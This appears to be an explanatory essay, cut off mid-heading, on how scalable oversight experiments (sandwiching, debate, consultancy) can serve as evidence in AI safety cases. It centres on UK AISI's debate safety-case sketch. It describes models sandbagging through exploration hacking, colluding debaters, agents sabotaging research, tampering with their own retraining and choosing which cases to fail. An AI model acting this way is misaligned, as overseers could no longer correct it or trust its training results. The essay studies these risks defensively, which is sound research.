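# Laboratory scalable oversight results as evidence in AI safety cases

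## Scalable oversight experiments and safety cases

Scalable oversight refers to methods for giving accurate feedback on an AI system's outputs when the supervisor could not reliably judge those outputs unaided. Machine learning researchers test these methods in experiments with numerical results, such as the share of questions on which a judge picked the right answer. A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades, and AI developers have now begun to work towards their own. Oversight experiments are an obvious place for them to look for evidence that a model behaves well.

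### Supervising work that nobody can check

Developers steer their models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. This requires raters who can judge the outputs correctly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model's answers about it are honest. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, note that judges' time is limited too. A check that takes an expert a month may be useless to a training run that needs thousands of ratings.

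Bad feedback is also harmful in itself. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will teach a model to sound truthful rather than be truthful. This fault may then lead to others. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) cites work in which language models went from simple ways of exploiting an inaccurate training signal, such as flattery, to tampering with their own reward.

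Scalable oversight is hard to test because if nobody can check the answers, nobody can tell whether an oversight method worked. Researchers therefore choose tasks on which somebody does know the answer, withhold it from the supervisor, and use it afterwards to score the result. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this is artificial, because no correct labels will exist for tasks that only a superhuman model can solve, but they use such labels for scientific purposes. They also evaluated their methods against the correct answers many times while refining them, although they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process. A developer could not refine a method in this way for a model whose work is beyond checking.

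### Four experimental set-ups

Suppose that a person with no medical training has to decide whether two medicines are safe to take together. A pharmacist knows. A large language model has absorbed a great deal of sound medical research along with much that is outdated or wrong, so it may well be able to give the right answer without reliably doing so. (Medical advice is also the illustration that Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, take over from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the first of these designs in 2021.)

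In **sandwiching** experiments, the model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who score the outcome. For example, laypeople may question a model about medicines, prompt it in different ways or retrain it, but they may not consult a pharmacist or a reference book. A pharmacist marks their answers only after they have finished.

In **debate**, one model argues that the combination is safe, another argues that it is dangerous, and the layperson reads the exchange and decides. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a debater facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth.

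**Consultancy** is the comparison condition for debate. A single model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the layperson can question it. Michael and colleagues introduced the standard version, in which the model must defend a randomly assigned answer and so argues for the wrong one half the time.

In **weak-to-strong training**, which involves no argument, the layperson labels thousands of pairs of medicines as safe or unsafe, making many mistakes. Researchers train the large model on those labels, then check it against the pharmacist's answers. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the model is more accurate than the labels it learned from. Researchers also train a second copy of the model on the pharmacist's answers, and its score is the ceiling, meaning the score the large model reaches with correct labels.

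How much a comparison with consultancy shows depends on how strong a baseline consultancy is. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a model that is actively dishonest half the time. An ordinary assistant would probably be right more often than that, and Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is likely a weak baseline. They therefore add another comparison, in which the judge answers the question without help. However, the basic situation of consultancy is common outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

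Hardly any of these experiments has a human supervising a superhuman AI system, which is the situation they are meant to inform. The studies use different stand-ins. Michael and colleagues used human judges but, for their main results, had people, many of them from New York University's debate team, play the expert debaters. Kenton and colleagues used only language models, with weaker models judging in place of people. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the fallible human labeller. Bowman and colleagues had people question a model, but used the answer keys of two existing tests in place of experts.

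The gap between supervisor and supervised is often artificial too. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the questions concerned science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not, apart from short quotations. Researchers call this an information asymmetry. The judge did start with almost no idea of the answer, giving probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates, but could have understood the story if allowed to read it. The layperson in the medicines example lacks the pharmacology, whereas this judge is like someone who could understand the leaflet but isn't allowed to see it. Kenton and colleagues make much the same complaint about earlier debate research, and include mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less able.

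### What a safety case contains

Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before that, companies in industries such as energy and transport had mostly assured safety by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, since a company could obey every rule without asking whether its plant was safe. In a safety case, the developer must show that the system is safe, and reviewers presume it unsafe until the argument convinces them.

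A safety case needs an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds. The objective has to concern outcomes, so the case must explain why passing the developer's tests makes the system safe enough, even if those tests were the best available. For illustration, Buhl, Sett and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least a thousand people, but no oversight experiment reports its results as a yearly probability of such an event.

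Many writers of AI safety cases use a notation called claims-arguments-evidence. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is data of whatever kind, and arguments are the inferences that lead from evidence to claims, or from lower claims to higher ones. The result is a tree with one top claim, subclaims beneath it and evidence at the tips. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) used the notation to argue that a model cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, extended part of that tree with invented details. One branch of it runs like this:

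- Top claim: deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Subclaim: the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.
    - Subclaim: if a new type of attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the system offline within seven days.
      - Subclaim: the emergency shutdown procedure works.
        - Evidence: the procedure succeeded in a test.

The test supports the claim about the procedure only if it represents real conditions, a further statement that Barrett and colleagues call a side-claim. This side-claim is easy to leave out, and without it the evidence shows only that a shutdown worked on the day of the test.

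A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Barrett and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undermining defeaters, which call the quality of the evidence into question, and undercutting defeaters, which break the inference from the evidence to the claim. In the example, a record of a real shutdown that took a month would rebut the claim, and a badly kept test log would undermine the evidence. Barrett and colleagues themselves raise the doubt that staff may not follow the procedure under pressure, which would undercut the inference even though the test took place and the log is accurate. Oversight experiments seem especially exposed to undercutting defeaters, because a careful study with a correct figure can still provide little evidence about the system in question.

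*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, holds that confidence in a case should depend on how many defeaters its authors have considered and dealt with, and how serious those were. It also asks them to keep a written record of these doubts and how they dealt with them. Safety cases for AI will face many defeaters. Engineers cannot derive a model's behaviour from its design, so, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes, they have to gather evidence about behaviour by testing.

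Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In aviation, the case develops alongside the system, from the first drawings to disposal, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a release after the developer has built the system. Feakins and colleagues also object that the cyber template at one point cites evidence directly for the claim about novel attacks, with no argument connecting the two. A developer who cites a debate accuracy as direct support for the claim "the model is honest" makes the same mistake, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the missing argument.

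### Unable, contained or trusted

The evidence a safety case needs depends on the kind of argument it makes. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts these arguments as follows.

An **inability argument** is an argument that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. To support it, testers work out how someone might use the system to cause a catastrophe, design simpler tasks that anyone following such a plan would have to complete, and show that the system fails these tasks even after training aimed at making it succeed.

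A **control argument** is an argument that the measures around a system, such as monitoring or isolation from the internet, prevent harm even if the system would be dangerous without them. Testers assume the worst about the system's intentions, look for the best strategy it could pursue if it were hostile, and try to show that the measures defeat that strategy.

A **trustworthiness argument** is that a system will not do great harm, even though it could, because it behaves as intended. This argument requires that developers have reliably evaluated the system's behaviour across a wide variety of circumstances and found it good, and that the good behaviour will continue throughout deployment.

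Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models grow more capable, because a more capable model passes more of the tests it was supposed to fail and finds more ways around its restrictions. The last argument is deference, in which people accept AI advisers' judgment that another system is safe, but someone must still show that the advisers are trustworthy.

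Oversight results matter mainly to trustworthiness arguments, which depend on the model having learned to behave well. If supervisors cannot tell good outputs from bad, training may have rewarded the bad ones, and the evaluations meant to reveal this have the same weakness. An inability argument rests on what a model fails to do, and testers can usually see the failure for themselves. Control arguments have some use for good overseers, because a monitor has to recognise bad actions, but they do not assume that the model has learned to behave well. Some safety cases may fit more than one category. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, whose 2025 sketch builds a safety case on debate training, say it is debatable whether theirs belongs under control, alignment (their word for trustworthiness) or both. They also say that nobody can yet make a strong argument along the lines of their sketch.

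Even a very good oversight result bears mainly on the premise that evaluation is reliable. Whether good behaviour lasts is a separate question, and Clymer and colleagues name two ways it can fail. Conditions in deployment may differ from those in testing, for instance because millions of users try harder to break the model than a handful of testers did. Some inputs may also be so rare that no test includes them, but common enough to appear in deployment.

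### From a measured result to a claim about a deployed system

All this was mostly a matter for research papers until September 2026, when it became a practical concern. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a wave of incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions. On 28 September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues and setting out early guidelines for that documentation. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but the company calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

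Applying the requirement to training partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases arrive only when the system is finished. It also makes oversight research more directly relevant to the decision, since a reinforcement learning run strengthens whatever its feedback rewards, and the experiments try to measure how accurate that feedback is. Cotra, writing three days before OpenAI's statement, doubted that the field was ready for anyone to audit such documents. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and Cotra judged the companies' safety claims too imprecise for outsiders to confirm or refute. In Cotra's view, the greatest need is for much more published evidence.

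More evidence would help, but a safety case also needs an argument that connects the evidence to its claims. Barrett and colleagues call the step involved "substitution", which turns "something measured" into "something useful". In their cyber example, the measured fact is that no novel attack in the past caused more than a billion dollars of damage in the week after its detection, and the useful claim is that an attack carried out with AI will not do so either. The fact could be true even if the claim is false. In oversight experiments, the measured fact is how often particular judges were right when supervising particular models on questions with an answer key. The useful claim concerns a different and probably stronger model, working on tasks with no answer key, after training that rewarded it for winning its overseer's approval. The question is what else a developer must establish before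 the measured fact supports that claim, and how much of it anyone has established so far.

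## Where an oversight result would enter a safety argument

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, wrote a sketch of a safety case based on debate. It contains a whole tree of claims, which shows where an experimental result would go and what else has to be true for that result to support a safety claim. The details are hypothetical, and a developer could not use the sketch as it stands because much of the evidence does not exist.

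### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent is somewhat better than people at this work, though not vastly better. Developers send it questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days to answer, for example how best to store context in a program that lets a model operate a computer. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. (Another copy of the model advises staff but cannot run code. It needs a separate argument, because it might manipulate the people it talks to.)

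Buhl and colleagues concentrate on research sabotage, in which the agent fakes data, plants bugs or reports false findings and the company then relies on them. To prevent this, the developer trains the agent to be honest, which in the sketch means giving correct answers, using a variant of debate called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, states how probable each claim is. The prover then picks a claim whose probability looks wrong, and the debate continues on that claim alone until it reaches something small enough for a judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this narrowing with code review, where a dispute about a large change to a program might come down to which version of a library the company runs, which a person can look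 up without understanding the program.

The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither could expect to win much more by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The agent's error rate does not drift past a limit, ε, during deployment.
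4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm in its setting.

The main boxes of evidence beneath these claims are as follows.

| What the developer must show | Evidence in the sketch | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can reach equilibrium | A proof | Mathematics |
| Training has settled down | Diminishing returns; outputs that look reasonable | Measurement of the training run |
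| Exploration hacking is the main way it could settle in the wrong place | None | Blank |
| The debaters have not held back good moves | "Exploration guarantees" | No known method |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive examination | A proof | Mathematics |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates | Experiment |
| The model that imitates those judges does so faithfully | Tests showing that it is unable to deceive | Experiment |
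| Small errors in probabilities do not change the answer | None | Blank |
| The error rate stays put in deployment | Continued training, correctly set up | Engineering check |
| Sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can get away with | Threat modelling and a calculation | Analysis |

Published debate experiments fit best in the part of the safety argument about human judges. Evidence that training has converged is also experimental, but it has to come from the developer's own training run, because showing that another model converged in a laboratory would not show that the developer's model had.

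### The boxes that need a proof

The developer needs a proof because nobody can check all of the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine a procedure, M, that lays out every possible argument and counterargument about a question and has a simulated human judge rule on every path through them. M would be impractical to run, but they assume it would give true answers. A debate follows only one path, but if the debaters are good enough, they can anticipate where the other paths would lead, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is stronger. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M.

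The main obstacle is obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published a proof that prover-estimator debate copes with them under certain conditions. The AI has to be able to answer the smaller claims in its own argument, and the argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims have little effect on the conclusion. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed, so a safety case should not treat even a proof as beyond doubt.

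The proof measures stability with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability x of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρx. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so in the worst case a 25% chance of error in each one is enough to overturn the conclusion for certain, which gives ρ = 4.

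The conditions are demanding. For debates *d* levels deep, the theorem guarantees an error rate below 5δ if each condition fails on at most a fraction δ/ρ^(d+1) of questions and neither model could gain that much by changing its strategy, on a scale where the largest reward in a round is 1. If a developer wants an error rate below 5% from debates three levels deep, with ρ = 4, then δ is 1% and ρ^(d+1) is 256, so the tolerance is one part in 25,600. Each further level makes the tolerance four times smaller. The proof's upper bound on the estimator's computing power also grows with the square of ρ^(d+1)/δ, which is 25,600 in this example. The models therefore have to be quite close to equilibrium, and a training curve that looks flat is weak evidence that they are.

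Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank because they were not sure how to support the claim. They regard stability as necessary for usefulness but perhaps not for safety, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects them, so the developer loses a correct answer but does not accept a false one. It is not known how often this would happen with real research questions. An agent whose arguments were nearly always rejected would be safe but not worth deploying.

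### Trial debates

The proof assumes that the human judgement at the end of a debate is correct. To support this assumption, Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates, in which researchers compare people's rulings with the truth wherever they know it. They worry only about systematic errors, because they expect random ones to average out over training. Trial debates should therefore measure more than average accuracy, which is what debate experiments mostly report. Two judges could each be right 90% of the time, with one making mistakes at random and the other always wrong about the same tenth of questions. A debater could learn to steer every dispute towards the questions that the second judge gets wrong.

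Buhl and colleagues themselves raise three defeaters to this evidence. The first is that judges who do well in a verifiable field such as mathematics may do badly in fields where nobody can verify the answers. One reason to expect this, given in the May 2025 research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team, is that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually well suited to alignment methods and so hide the methods' failures. The second is that, in fields without known answers, researchers can check whether the rulings look reasonable and whether judges fall for familiar biases, but there may be other biases that nobody is aware of. The third is that nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough, and even a perfect measurement of the error would not settle that.

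Trial debates could also miss a failure that isn't caused by the judge's incompetence. A prover might use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only the last small claim could then rule on it correctly even though the overall conclusion is false. Some versions of debate prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues concede that prover-estimator debate does not.

Existing experiments only loosely match this part of the sketch. According to Buhl and colleagues, most of them used simple debates, with little splitting into smaller claims, on a single dataset of questions about stories. The judge in the sketch instead has to rule on one small claim at the end of a long chain.

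The sketch also relies on AI research being a field where people are less prone to systematic error. A year later, three of its four authors were much more pessimistic about this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research involves many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Breaking such a question down leaves smaller questions that still call for judgement, and experts may disagree about those too. If the paper is right, the part of the safety argument about human judges is especially hard to support for alignment research, which is among the work the sketch's agent is supposed to do.

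### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries out. A model that understood this could avoid some behaviour during training to keep it from being reinforced. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, define exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result.

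Suppose the prover puts a false finding in a paper. The estimator, which in the sketch is the same agent trained to play both sides, could expose it but almost never points out flaws of that kind. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes critics like this, which give useful criticisms a very low probability. Training then almost never reveals how much reward the criticism would have earned. Rewards level off and the outputs look reasonable, as they would if the debaters had run out of better moves. Exploration hacking is thus an undercutting defeater for the evidence of convergence, because the measurements can be accurate even when the debaters are far from the equilibrium that the proof is about.

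This is why the sketch requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain them and call this "a major gap". They also leave blank the evidence for treating exploration hacking as the main danger at this point, and say that this is mostly a hunch. Training might also get stuck on a mediocre strategy, and they have no good evidence against that.

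The same gap weakens the prover's average reward as a measure of whether training succeeded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer could use this measure because the reward falls below a known threshold if the AI cannot find stable arguments whose smaller claims it can answer. However, the proof assumes that the estimator plays about as well as it can. If the estimator holds back, a prover could earn a high reward with false answers.

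Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for exploration hacking. For example, a developer could freeze the prover and continue training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the prover had not been holding back. But the test works only if the estimator does its best during the extra training, and it might also be holding back. Redwood Research proposes training critics intensively to find flaws that people have planted or already know about, but notes that this may not draw out criticisms that no human could have made. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect developers will need new methods for examining a model's internals.

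Exploration hacking is no longer purely hypothetical. Jang and colleagues showed that models trained to resist reinforcement learning can succeed, although monitors could detect them.

Buhl and colleagues see one advantage in reducing so much of the problem to exploration: a developer would only have to show that the model was not passing up reward, without having to define or detect scheming. A commenter on the version of the sketch that UK AISI posted online doubts that this makes the problem easier. The commenter thinks that a developer who could guarantee that a model tries every good move it knows of could also get it to reveal any knowledge that people can verify, and that this contains most of the difficulty of alignment. The commenter also expects debaters to keep improving for as long as training continues, so returns might never visibly diminish and the developer would need another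 way to decide when the debaters were good enough.

Marie Buhl, replying in the online discussion as Marie_DB, addresses the related worry that the two debaters might collude to deceive the judge. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out, so a working exploration guarantee would also be evidence against collusion. Buhl adds that nobody knows yet whether any of the suggested methods will work. The reply does not seem to resolve the commenter's point, because whether a model is passing up reward, though a clearer question than whether it is scheming, may be just as hard to answer.

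### Why the setting has to tolerate mistakes

Even if everything so far held, the agent would still be wrong in some cases. Buhl and colleagues therefore adopt an assumption from the researcher Paul Christiano that the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a small number of bad actions cannot cause unacceptable harm. Let *c* be the most harm a single decision can do, and *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. The stakes are low if *c* times *k* is small compared with everything that could be lost.

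Retraining matters because the agent may meet different questions in deployment than in training. In the sketch, the developer continues to hold debates about the agent's answers and actions during deployment, and regularly retrains it on the results. A copy of the model also checks each finished paper in several debates, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes all of them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that over *T* decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system would grow no faster than *ck*√*T* + *ceT*, where *e* is the error rate that debate training leaves behind. As deployment goes on, the first term shrinks to almost nothing per decision, but the second stays at *ce* per decision because retraining cannot remove errors that the judge does not recognise.

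To judge whether the remaining errors are tolerable, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much damage as a highly competent saboteur could manage. They then ask how many bad actions effective sabotage would take, and call this number Z. If ε were one in a thousand and the agent took 10,000 actions between resets, it would take about ten bad actions, so Z would have to be comfortably larger than ten. UK AISI's agenda notes that learning theory usually treats failures as randomly distributed, whereas an advanced model might be able to choose which cases it fails on. Ten failures in 10,000 actions may be harmless if they are random but not if the model chose them, and the error rate alone does not show whether it did.

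Buhl has called the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might tamper with its own retraining or persuade people to relax the restrictions. Continued training could also make it capable of sabotage in fewer actions than the threat modelling assumed. Buhl and colleagues do not expect the claim to hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. A low average error rate is not enough when a single mistake could be disastrous, and neither is retraining, because it happens after the mistake.

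### Four claims that a developer might cite a result for

Suppose that judges answer 60% of a set of questions correctly in consultancy and 80% in debate. A developer might cite this invented result in support of any of the following claims, which run from weak to strong:

- Debate worked once. In this experiment, judges who read debates were right 80% of the time.
- Debate beat a baseline in this experiment.
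- Debate will beat the baseline on the system that the developer wants to deploy.
- Debate will keep that system's errors below ε.

Experimental results show that a method worked and that it beat a baseline. The sketch requires errors to stay below ε and doesn't include a comparison with a baseline. The agent's error rate can be low enough even if consultancy might have done equally well, and it can be too high for safety even if the method beat consultancy by a wide margin.

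A developer whose oversight method beats a baseline in the laboratory has to argue for external validity, meaning that the method would also beat the baseline in deployment, with a more capable model and harder questions. At present this argument relies largely on extrapolation. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, where they can judge whether the methods worked.

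Even perfect external validity would not establish ε, because the experiment measures a relative improvement and ε is an absolute limit. In the example, debate halves the judges' errors from 40% to 20%. If it did the same in the company's datacentre, one ruling in five would still be wrong. The 20% is also the judges' error rate, whereas ε limits the error rate of an agent trained on such rulings. The agent might do better than its judges if their mistakes are random and cancel out, or much worse if their mistakes follow a pattern that it learns to exploit. A developer therefore cannot use the judges' error rate as ε, even as a cautious estimate.

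Comparisons with a baseline are still useful for deciding which method to develop. They can also be strong evidence against a safety case. If debate did not help judges even with easy questions and cooperative debaters, a developer would have good reason to doubt that it would work in the datacentre. Experiments have provided this kind of negative evidence before, and UK AISI credits them with revealing the problem of obfuscated arguments.

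### Why write a safety case with holes in it

Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch to find out which evidence is missing. UK AISI says in its agenda that the value of one piece of alignment research often depends on what other people are doing, so researchers struggle to tell which problems are critical and drift towards those that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on. By laying out the whole argument and showing its gaps, the institute hopes to pass separate problems to specialists, such as complexity theorists and cognitive scientists, who need not work on the rest.

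In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the same project, Pfau says that purely empirical testing cannot easily cover every case in advance, while a full proof that a model only ever gives safe outputs seems very hard to obtain. The sketch is therefore a compromise in which theory would show that the equilibrium is safe, and data would show that training had reached it.

This gives experimenters narrower questions than whether debate works. UK AISI wants experiments that make small changes to the probabilities in a debate to see whether the conclusion changes, which would be a first step towards filling the blank box for stability. It also wants researchers to build a dataset that shows whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice, and to compare ways of having people judge the small claims.

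Researchers have since worked on some of the gaps. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues was already under way when the sketch appeared, so the sketch had little to do with it. The agenda also called for models deliberately trained to exploration hack, and Jang and colleagues built some within a year, citing the sketch to explain why the problem matters. Researchers can now test candidate exploration guarantees on these models, though Jang and colleagues did not produce a guarantee themselves.

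## What sandwiching experiments with people show

UK AISI's sketch calls for trial debates, in which people judge questions whose answers the researchers know. Sandwiching experiments have tested people on such questions since 2022, mostly by having them talk to a single model. The important comparison for a safety case is between the accuracy of a person with the model's help and the accuracy of the model alone. Beating an unaided person is much easier, because someone who knows nothing about a subject can do it by copying the model's answers.

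### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, were the first to try Cotra's 2021 proposal. They used a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, which is weak by current standards, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first set, MMLU, comes largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students, and many of its questions require specialised knowledge. The second, QuALITY, tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Reading one takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model, which received the full text.

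Participants could interact with the model only by chatting with it, and they could not search the web. They could restart the conversation to clear the model's earlier answers, which helped expose inconsistencies. Ten people took part, five for each set. Each answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues left one person in each group out of the results because these two outscored the model unaided, with 84% and 89%. The design requires supervisors who know less than the model, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these people out makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless.

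| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (MMLU, estimate) or readers without a time limit (QuALITY) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model therefore scored about ten points higher than the model alone on both sets. Some of this gain may have come from better prompting. Participants found that the model argued for the right answer more often if they asked it to work in steps, or asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question. Bowman and colleagues think researchers could automate such techniques, which would raise the model's own score without any human judgement.

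Participants also became overconfident. On MMLU, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

### Telling participants the answers

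Sandwiching eventually aims for a method that people could apply correctly at the first attempt, with no experts to tell them whether it had worked. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this condition by telling participants the correct answer after every question. This feedback probably taught participants little about the subject matter, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work, but it let them discover which strategies were working. Someone supervising a model on a real problem would have to decide without such feedback when a strategy was reliable enough to use, and the experiment did not test whether people can do this.

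Every sandwiching experiment requires someone who knows the answers, so a developer needs a separate argument to apply the results to tasks that nobody can check.

### Pooling knowledge without judging arguments

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, examined the transcripts to find out how participants had outperformed the model. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. In *Confirmation Bias*, a shorter version of the same work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may have achieved some of the gain simply by answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

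An invented example shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, scoring about 55. A model gets 60 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 familiar questions and copies the model on the others, the score is 40 + 36 = 76. This is close to the MMLU results, even though the person has not assessed any arguments. If a later model knew everything the person knows, the gain over the model alone would disappear.

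The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably talk for longer about hard questions, which they would get wrong more often anyway. The explanation also doesn't fit QuALITY, where nobody knew the story beforehand and the length of the conversation made no difference. There, participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the text. This checks the model, but it requires a source the overseer can trust and search.

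### Two experiments with a stronger baseline

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own in which outside knowledge would be little help. They wrote or adapted two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions so that the model was right on exactly three quarters of them, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. Their baseline was **open consultancy**, in which the model argues for the answer it favours instead of one the researchers assign.

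In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The instructions included the strategies that Bowman's participants had recommended. Half of the people also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model alone scored 75%, a statistically significant difference. A comparison with only unaided people would have shown the improvement but not this gap. People who had read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments.

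The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for $17.50 a question, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4. Half also received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. People with the list scored 73%, people without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 scored 75%. Partway through, the researchers began paying $15 for each correct answer, but participants who joined after that still scored 74% to 75%.

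Neither form of assistance therefore gave an overall advantage over just consulting the model. Better assistance might have done so. Experts thought that when GPT-4's answer was wrong, only 39% of its research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods with laypeople, and that their results provide little evidence about how promising scalable oversight is in general.

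### Deference and confirmation bias

A person does better than the model only if they correct more of its mistakes than they add of their own. In the first experiment, the model was right 576 times and wrong 192 times. Participants were right in 72 of the cases where it was wrong, but their overall accuracy implies that they were wrong or undecided in about 100 of the cases where it was right, so they were less accurate than the model.

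Not all of those 72 cases were successful oversight. In 20 of them the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, and four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. But in 40 cases participants caught the model in contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that these strategies would not help against a model that lies consistently or holds a consistent but false belief.

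In the other 120 cases, participants failed to correct the model. One reason is that people who knew little about surgery or Lojban, and knew that the model was usually right, had good grounds for accepting its answer. Deferring limits how much they can improve on the model's score, because someone who always defers will score exactly as well as the model.

The second experiment also showed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after their research. When GPT-4 was wrong, the research on average made them more confident in its answer, whether or not they had the list of research questions.

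Their written explanations suggest why. Many participants took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One, who had found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", concluded that the AI must be correct. But a wrong answer to a legal question can contain many true statements about the law, and confirming them does not show that the conclusion follows.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the wide range fits the idea that seeing the model's answer moves people's scores closer to the model's own, which helps the weakest researchers and holds back the strongest.

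### Why a consultant that is wrong half the time hides this

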